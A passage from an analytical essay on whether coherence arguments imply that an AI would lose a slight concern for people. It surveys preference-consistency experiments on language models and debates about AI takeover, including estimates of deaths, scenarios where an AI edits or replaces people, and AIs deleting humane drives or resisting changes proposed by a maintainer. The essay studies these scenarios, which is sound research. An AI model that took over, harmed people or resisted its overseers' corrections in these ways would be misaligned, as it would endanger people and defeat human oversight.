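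Forced choice makes completeness especially hard to measure. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, but a model forced to choose may answer decisively even where its preferences have a gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they preferred the options equally or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally once it could give a neutral answer. Its exchange rate of ten to one may therefore reflect how it breaks ties when forced to choose, more than how it would act if it could treat people equally.

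Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording mattered. They translated the questions into other languages, changed the spelling and labels, and inserted long passages about software. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

Two sets of answers can be highly correlated even when one is systematically shifted. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores people's economic and social views from −10 to 10. Models' answers to the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of at least 0.92, but the paraphrase moved the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points in English. Correlation mostly reflects the large differences between answers, so it can stay high while many answers move slightly in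 the same direction. A change in a weak concern could produce the same pattern.

### Newer measurements

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. Other models judged the texts without being shown which outcome was at stake.

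Texts written for an outcome the model preferred beat texts written for one it ranked low only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling a model to make a strong effort raised its win rate to 76.8 percent, so the models could have done better. Offering to fund something harmful lowered the win rate to 40.5 percent. The models may have ignored the milder differences because the sponsor was obviously fictional, or because a competent writer does equally good work for either cause. Still, the experiment shows that a model can give consistent answers about outcomes without making an effort to bring about the ones it prefers.

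A model can rank options consistently but still be inconsistent about how much it prefers one to another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a customer and asked how much the customer would pay for different flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked what change in price would make the customer indifferent between two offers. If the customer would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, and both have the same price, the answer should be $50.

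For every model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance could explain in at least 42 percent of comparisons. In up to 12.5 percent, they clearly ranked the offers in opposite orders, much as people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. The best single utility function differed from the models' answers by an average of 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. These were judgements about a customer, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are equally inconsistent.

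Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when an outcome gets better. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and produced seven versions of each, from worst to best, by varying one property. When choosing between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97 percent of the time. The researchers then had the models compare each version with 30 other statements. A consistent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome over a given statement as the outcome improves. On average, the models met this condition for only 59.5 percent of the seven-version series.

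This standard is strict because a series fails if the model's rate of choosing the outcome dips at any of six steps. If dips were independent, dips at 8 percent of steps would produce the average. A dip from 50 to 48 percent counts as a failure but isn't evidence of a cycle. The result is therefore compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found.

It does cast doubt on the claim that consistency grows with capability. The mid-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was more consistent than the full-sized version, and a small Llama model was about as consistent as the full-sized version. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering made it more consistent at every size.

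### Whether weak concerns shrink

None of these studies tested whether weak concerns shrink as models become more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues varied one property at a time, so they didn't measure how a model weighs a minor concern against a major one.

Their data do contain a hint. A model that completely ignores a property will choose the worst and best versions equally often, and a constant rate has no dips. It therefore passes their test of consistency. A separate test looks for a statistically clear trend in a model's choices as the property improves. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed the consistency test more often but showed a clear trend less often. These are the percentages of series that passed each test:

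| Size of GPT-5.4 | No dips, without reasoning | No dips, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25 | 58 | 86 | 77 |
| Mini | 54 | 74 | 82 | 70 |
| Standard | 41 | 59 | 77 | 66 |

Reasoning may have made the models pay less attention to the varied property, or they may have cared about it as much as before but become more decisive about other differences. For example, if a model always prefers a cure for a disease to any generator, improving the generator won't change its choice, however much it cares about generators.

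The usual measures of fit can't establish whether an agent has lost a weak concern. Suppose the concern accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the agent's utilities and is unrelated to everything else it cares about. If the agent loses that concern, its new utilities will have a correlation of √0.99, or about 0.995, with the old ones. If both parts of its utility follow normal distributions, only about 3 percent of its choices between random pairs will change. A fit that predicts 94 percent of choices could easily fail to show the loss.

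A better test would use outcomes that differ only in the weak concern and in money. For example, a researcher could ask how much money a model would give up to make a friend more comfortable, then repeat the question for versions of the model that differ in consistency. The answers would show whether the friend's comfort loses value relative to money as consistency increases.

### Having many aims

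A consistent agent can have any number of aims, because a utility function can have any number of terms. An agent with a single aim can also be inconsistent. The coffee drinker cared only about taste but violated transitivity, and the investor Herb cared only about returns but had cyclic preferences.

Single-minded behaviour can come from the shape of the utility function. Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources between two aims, giving x to the first and y to the second, so that x + y = 1. If it maximises

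$$0.999x + 0.001y$$

it gives the second aim nothing, because moving any amount from the first aim to the second loses 999 times as much as it gains. It still cares about the second aim. If it could get 1,000 units of y for each unit of x it gave up, it would put everything into y. If it instead maximises

$$0.999\ln x + 0.001\ln y$$

then the best division satisfies

$$\frac{0.999}{x} = \frac{0.001}{y}$$

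and the second aim gets 0.001. Both functions give the second aim the same small weight, and both rank every possible division consistently. The difference is that the logarithm has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra amount given to an aim adds less utility than the one before. How quickly returns diminish also matters:

| What the agent values in each aim | Share the second aim gets |
|---|---|
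| the amount | 0 |
| the square root of the amount | about 0.000001 |
| the logarithm of the amount | 0.001 |
| minus one divided by the amount | about 0.031 |

Even with diminishing returns, the second aim can get nothing. In the last three rows, the first tiny amount given to an aim is extremely valuable. If the agent values ln(1 + x) and ln(1 + y) instead, that amount is much less valuable, and the second aim gets nothing until the agent has more than 998 units to divide. With 10,998 units, the second aim gets 10.

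The curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted have diminishing returns, so a lopsided exchange rate needn't lead to lopsided behaviour. Suppose a model's curves for lives in two countries have the same slope a, but it values one life in the first country as much as ten in the second. Suppose also that it could save 100 people in total and that the utilities for the two countries add up. It would then maximise

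$$a\ln x + a\ln y + \text{constant}$$

and save 50 people from each country. The ten-to-one rate affects only the constant. Mazeika and colleagues valued each good separately, so this depends on the untested assumption that the utilities add up.

### Whether coherence restricts behaviour at all

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that we can infer even less from coherence about what an agent will do. For a creature that just twitches on the ground, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else, counting the entire history of the world as part of the situation. The creature maximises this function perfectly. We can do the same for any behaviour, so we can't infer from the fact that an agent maximises expected utility whether it will pursue goals in any recognisable way.

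This is the most extreme version of counting mushroom pizza as two different options. For example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may just have wanted a holiday.

Grace accepts that some utility function fits any behaviour but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. An agent's actual preferences may conflict even if an observer can invent consistent ones that explain its actions. In Grace's example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it really wants a good membership at a low price, it is paying an extra dollar a week for morning classes it can't attend, so it has a reason to change.

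Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple is more likely to drive off, once they settle the argument. Similarly, inner conflicts can make some future behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. The pressure to resolve them may come from the agent itself, its designers or more coherent competitors.

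This is a good answer to the claim that coherence has no effect on behaviour, but it requires an agent to have preferences distinct from its behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't clear when something inside an agent counts as a preference. Shah agrees that an agent with simple aims has reason to pursue them consistently, but he argues that coherence arguments don't show that an intelligent system must have such aims.

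Grace's guess that a repaired agent will stay close to its starting point is also less reassuring than it sounds. Her creature with the red and blue balls settled on valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. If that rate stays the same however many balls it has, its utility is linear, and it will trade away as many blue balls as it can when someone offers it red balls for eleven blue ones each. Before the repair, it was indifferent at any rate from ten to fifteen, so it might have kept some of each colour. A creature that offered fewer blue balls for each additional red one could be just as consistent and keep both colours.

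### Values that depend on context

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that researchers should stop assuming advanced AI will maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function, a property it calls strong coherence. People and other animals don't behave this way, as their values influence them in some contexts and not in others. Friendship and play probably evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people value them for their own sake. According to the essay, training will probably have a similar effect on AI, strengthening whatever ways of thinking led to success in particular situations.

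One reader replied that an agent can have values of this kind and still become more coherent by resolving the conflicts it notices among the things it cares about. But turning itself into a maximiser of one utility function might require changes that go against its existing preferences. This middle position is plausible, since an agent has little reason to remove an inconsistency that rarely harms it.

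Another reply is that an agent with varied, changeable values could still build a machine that maximises a fixed function. The essay responds that nobody knows how to design a capable machine like this, because developers can only train capable systems and see what emerges. That may be true of current methods, but it isn't a reason to think such a machine is impossible.

Even a strongly coherent agent could have many aims. Its fixed utility function can include friendship, play and any number of other terms, and the value of each can depend on the situation. Strong coherence does rule out changes to the function itself.

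### Inconsistent mistakes

Some researchers use "incoherence" for how unpredictable a model's mistakes are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a task into two parts. Bias is the part that remains when one averages over many attempts, and variance is the part that comes from differences between attempts. They define

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

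A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. The score approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from random variation.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among Qwen3 models, this share was lower for larger models on easy questions, but the same or higher on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that bias could dominate if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective.

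A model with a high error-incoherence score can still have consistent preferences, and can even perform well. Suppose a model answers a question with two options correctly with probability q. Under squared error, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is q. A model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.9, while one that is right 10 percent of the time scores 0.1.

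The measure also requires a correct answer, which a question about preferences may not have. A model that always chose as the pizza eater does would have cyclic preferences, but its choices would have no variance. Another model might rank the three pizzas consistently on average but occasionally pick one it ranks lower at random, so its choices would vary between attempts even though its preferences contained no cycle.

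## A machine that cares slightly about people

An AI with consistent preferences can have many aims, and one of them could be the welfare of people. Some researchers think that even a tiny weight on this aim might lead an AI that had taken control of the world to let people live. Others expect the AI to lose the concern, or to act on it in ways that people would hate.

In 2023 Nate Soares published an essay arguing that caring about other kinds of minds is part of the human inheritance, and that an AI won't acquire it just by being intelligent. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, agreed that such caring isn't automatic but thought AIs might well be slightly kind. By kindness he meant respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, and he measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on doing so.

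### The case for a trillionth

Christiano thinks humanity would use far more than a millionth of its resources to protect the preferences of weak agents. A trillionth of an AI's resources could be enough to keep people alive, so anyone who expects AI to devote less than that to them must expect it to be about a million times less kind than people. He adds that selection pressure against such a small concern is negligible, because acting on it takes almost none of an agent's resources.

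He also argues that a mind with many mixed preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If an AI has N independent drives, and each has a probability p of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If an AI has a million drives and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being kind, it will almost certainly have at least one kind drive. But if only one kind drive in a thousand would lead to a future that people would welcome, the chance of the AI having such a drive is about 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show where the two sides differ. Soares granted that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would care in that way. An AI's drives also come from the same training, so it has fewer independent chances than the formula suggests.

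Eliezer Yudkowsky listed about ten facts about human history that helped to make people kind, such as their need to trade favours, and concluded that an AI was very unlikely to develop in the same way. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that if many separate factors each add a little kindness, other minds probably have factors of their own, and the totals will vary less than if everything depended on one lucky accident. Totals do vary less when they combine many separate factors, but the argument assumes that AIs have factors comparable to those in people. Christiano suggested that training AIs to imitate people and rewarding them for seeming kind could be such factors. He found one opposing argument compelling, that evolution shaped people before they were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He replied that this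 difference matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that sparing people would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. It might not be enough if the AI is impatient, is racing rivals, or never gets round to such a minor priority. The motive might come from trade with other civilisations instead of from caring about people. A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that the AI itself would care at about 1 percent. All these numbers are guesses, and neither Greenblatt nor Christiano finds them reassuring. Greenblatt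 expects a takeover to kill about half of all people, and Christiano gave it about a 50 percent chance of killing billions.

The same reader gave an example in which an AI that cares slightly about people wouldn't give up even a small share of its resources to spare them. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to spare 8 billion people. But if it could reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, and it would kill everyone rather than give up that much. Its preferences are consistent, and its concern for people hasn't changed. It would give up the galaxy only if its concern for people grew with its wealth or its other aims had diminishing returns, as in the examples of an agent dividing resources between two aims.

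### Conflicts among the AI's own drives

Coherence would most directly threaten an AI's slight concern for people if that concern were part of an inconsistency. This can happen if the concern is a rule for near-ties, but not if it is a small weight in a sum. Suppose an AI will always spare one more village rather than build one more factory, because a single factory makes so little difference to its plans, but would rather have a thousand factories than a thousand villages. If it compares the options one village at a time, its preferences form a cycle, like those of the self-torturer.

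If the arguments against cycles succeed, the AI should change its preferences. It could decide that a village is worth more than a factory, however many are at stake, which would make its concern much stronger. It could also stop sparing villages. A coherence theorem would support making some repair, but it wouldn't determine which of these to choose.

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online resource for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might resolve conflicts of this kind differently from people. People torn between spite and harmony may tend to choose harmony as they grow wiser. An AI's conflicts, they say, may be between stranger drives, such as whatever leads a chatbot to inflame a user's psychosis and whatever leads it to make things up, and it will settle them using its other strange drives. They are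 right that something besides consistency has to settle such conflicts. Their pessimism comes from what they expect those other drives to be like, and no coherence theorem bears on that.

### What it means to respect people's preferences

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where much of this debate took place, thinks an AI might start out kind in Christiano's sense and then lose that kindness through reflection. He thinks concepts such as "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" may be too confused to survive much reflection. He compares Christiano to someone in a pre-modern society who worries that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People found that the concept of gods didn't describe anything, and what they had cared about turned into something else, without their deciding to sacrifice the gods to some other value. Habryka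 suspects that after enough reflection he might give no special consideration to those alive now over others who could exist.

Christiano doubted that people would abandon nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect. He thought impartiality between existing and possible creatures was typical of utilitarians and rare among others.

Much depends on whether reflection makes a concept more precise or replaces it. Someone who makes "bald" more precise may reclassify borderline cases, but won't start calling a man with a full head of hair bald. Similarly, an AI could refine its idea of respecting preferences and still count killing people who want to live as a clear failure to do so. Habryka's argument requires the AI to replace the concept. That can happen, but the example of people giving up their gods is poor evidence of how often, because they did so after concluding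 that the gods didn't exist, and an AI won't discover that people don't exist.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another resource for the book, shows that even a modest refinement of an AI's concern for people leaves many outcomes possible. Suppose an AI cares slightly about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish within a small budget, including, eventually, somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all life forms nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations, and don't expect an AI to care about people even this much.

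People's inconsistency makes this harder. Soares imagined creatures who approve of every step an AI takes for them and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. An AI that granted the self-torturer's wish every week would turn his dial all the way up. To avoid this, it would have to choose a way to make his preferences consistent, and the axioms don't determine which one, for the AI or for him. Christiano answered that an AI needn't solve this problem to avoid killing everyone, since respecting someone usually includes leaving them some control over their own life. He seems right about survival, though an AI could leave people alive and still serve them badly.

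Coherence theorems are mostly irrelevant to this mechanism because they take the descriptions of the options as given, and an AI that clarifies a concept changes those descriptions. A more relevant kind of theorem appears in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values if doing so doesn't take too many resources. It also proves that refinement can resolve some dilemmas between values that the agent can't measure on a common scale, without imposing such a scale. So an AI has a reason to clarify its concern for people, and may be able to do so without giving anything up. But the expected benefit is to the agent as a whole, and the result doesn't guarantee that each of its values survives.

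*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) applies a version of this argument to language models that behave like kind people. It argues that if developers trained Claude, Anthropic's model, into a superintelligence, the model would have to work out how a superintelligent Claude would behave, and its answer might differ from what people would want after reflection. People who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. This weakens the contrast between people and AI, but it doesn't show that they would end up with similar values.

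### Stronger preferences about people

An AI might keep its concern for people unchanged but have stronger preferences for other things. Soares said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them to develop and learn the meaning of friendship. He pointed out that an agent can easily devote no resources to an aim, even one that requires very few, if it prefers a nearby alternative.

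Suppose an AI gives a weight of 1 to people getting what they want and a weight of 5 to people being easy to predict. It can leave people as they are, edit their minds or replace them with machines, and each option takes the same resources. It would prefer editing people to leaving them alone, and leaving them alone to replacing them. Its concern for people getting what they want still has a weight of 1, but doesn't change the outcome.

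Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human conservation. People want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, many would remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about people too. They add that giving an AI some human values isn't the same as giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI that had every human value except a taste for novelty might repeat the same best day forever.

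Christiano replied that people usually try something else when the creatures they want to help hate the proposed help. Respect for another's preferences can limit how one helps, and an AI with that kind of respect would rule out the edits without weighing them against other options. By the end of the exchange, Soares had become somewhat more inclined to think that an uncontrolled AI would keep people and distort them rather than kill them.

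The AI in the example is already coherent, and it edits people because doing so maximises its utility. It doesn't need to change its own preferences to do this, so coherence theorems give no reason to expect this behaviour or to rule it out.

Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and puts the chance that such motives would cause many deaths at about 8 percent. One reason is that an AI might pick up odd preferences about people from its training but, on reflection, would probably endorse something less specific than preferences about the particular people now alive. This is plausible, but it also counts against the AI keeping a small kindness towards those people, which is just as specific.

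### A taste for simpler values

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how an AI's values might become less specific. An agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Utilitarians do this when they replace many moral intuitions with concern for welfare. The process involves a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism.

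An agent can discard a minor value without ever coming to oppose it. Suppose an AI has ten equally complex values and replaces nine of them with a single value of the same complexity. The remaining original value goes from a tenth of the total complexity to half. Ngo suggests that the AI might then discard it, because doing so would simplify its values so much. If the discarded value were a slight concern for people, hardly any of the AI's everyday choices would change.

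Systematisation can also strengthen a concern. Ngo's examples include people who extend their concern for those around them to a much wider circle, and an AI that merges human morality and a wish to cooperate with other AIs into benevolence towards all agents. He also doubts that AIs will take simplification to extremes. Artificial networks have more capacity than brains, so they may need simplicity less, and an AI that starts out only as conservative as people would still hesitate to adopt values its earlier self would find alien.

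A reader of *Value systematization* asked why an agent that values three things for their own sake would ever replace them with a fourth, when it could use the fourth as a shortcut and keep checking it against the other three. Ngo answered that values are often undefined where they conflict, and that a capable mind will try to fix parts of its thinking that don't make sense. This is a good reason to fill the gaps, but Ngo's process is more drastic than that. As the choice between law and the clarinet showed, a completion keeps every strict preference, so it can make a concern's weight tiny but not zero. To discard the concern, an agent has to want something more than a complete ranking.

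Coherence theorems neither require nor rule out a preference for simpler values, because a utility function with a million terms satisfies their axioms as well as a function with one.

The same reader thought an agent might delete a value that its other values always outweigh, to save the effort of considering it, but would keep one that sometimes affects its decisions. A slight concern for people might always be outweighed until the AI is powerful enough to spare them while giving up almost nothing else it values. An AI that foresaw this could keep the concern until then, but training doesn't take future situations into account, so it could remove the concern first.

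### Drives that the AI doesn't endorse

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to remove humane drives deliberately. They write that even if developers gave it some, it might undo that progress "in an afternoon" after deciding that it would rather have other goals. As in the curiosity example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, the AI may drop a drive that it values only as a means to something else.

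Kindness could go the same way if the AI is kind only because kindness earns approval. If it cares about people for their own sake, however, it has a reason to keep caring, like Yudkowsky and Soares's AI that wants giant cheesecakes. It can see that it will spare more people if it goes on wanting them to live. Let ε be the weight of the concern, L the expected harm to people if the AI drops it, and k the cost of keeping it. The AI keeps the concern if

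$$\varepsilon L > k$$

The reasons for and against keeping an extra drive may both be extremely weak. An AI with even a slight preference for tidier goals might therefore remove the drive, while one without that preference might keep it indefinitely.

The boundary between means and ends may not be sharp either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people can become attached to something that began as a means, such as a familiar drive to the shops, and miss it when they move away. An AI that formed attachments this way might come to value kindness it first learned as a way to please its trainers. They expect AIs to be strange in their own ways instead of ours, which is reasonable but doesn't tell us whether AIs will form this kind of attachment.

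Coherence theorems don't determine which of an agent's impulses count as preferences, so they are irrelevant to whether an AI should endorse its kindness. If the kindness is already part of the utility function the AI maximises, the inequality gives the AI some reason to protect it. That reason comes from the AI's wish to satisfy its utility function, and a large enough k outweighs that reason.

### What experiments on present models could show

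Yudkowsky and Soares point out that today's AIs don't understand their own networks well enough to redesign themselves, so experiments can test these mechanisms only on a small scale. Asking a model what it would change isn't enough. When they asked ChatGPT in 2025, it said it would like a better memory and a better grasp of emotion, but they gave the answer little weight because language models will also say they are hungry.

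Researchers would first need a model with a slight concern for people that applies generally. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits. Researchers could learn little about whether a real concern survives from a model that had learned only to pass a test.

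Researchers could find preference cycles that involve the slight concern for people, show them to the model and record which preference it changes. They could compare the results with those from similar cycles that don't involve the concern. If the model usually gave up the concern, that would be evidence of a tendency that coherence alone doesn't explain. They would need many repetitions, because models' answers vary. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half the questions in an emoji-choice task when asked each one five times with little randomness.

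To test Habryka's argument, researchers need to look at what happens in clear cases. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated values with its quick replies and with its replies after four steps of reasoning. Researchers could use this design to test whether a model that respects people's wishes still does so after reasoning about what a wish is. If only its handling of borderline cases changed, the model would be making its concept of a wish more precise. If it began to override plain requests to be left alone, that would support Habryka's argument. The scale for stated values has only three points (encourage, neutral and discourage), so researchers would need a finer one to measure a slight concern.

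It is easier to test how a slight concern for people interacts with stronger preferences. A researcher could ask a model to choose between helping people as they wish and doing nothing, then add an option to "improve" them using the same resources. If the model first chose to help and then switched to improving people against their wishes, its behavior would match Soares's prediction.

If a model prefers simplicity, that preference should show when it has to shorten its own principles. Researchers could ask for versions of different lengths and see whether minor concerns disappear only when space is short. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly revised themselves across 54 runs. Every model expressed clarity, curiosity and honesty as values in at least five of its nine runs. It is notable that curiosity survived, given Yudkowsky and Soares's example, but these were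 prominent values, and a model may not act on the values it states. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary through more than 100 revisions, and a blind judge couldn't tell the changes apart.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) has a design for testing whether models edit out a drive. In one scenario, a maintainer proposes to permanently end one attribute of a model's deployment, and the model, which has no task-related reason to resist, approves or rejects the proposal. In another, the model chooses what to pass on to a second deployment, and the options include its long-term objective and its stable preferences. Researchers could make the attribute a slight concern for people and vary what the model gains by losing it. If the model gave up the concern for no gain but kept equally weak concerns about other things, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If it gave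 up the concern only for a large enough gain, it would be treating the concern as one of its own preferences, and the researchers could measure how large the gain had to be.
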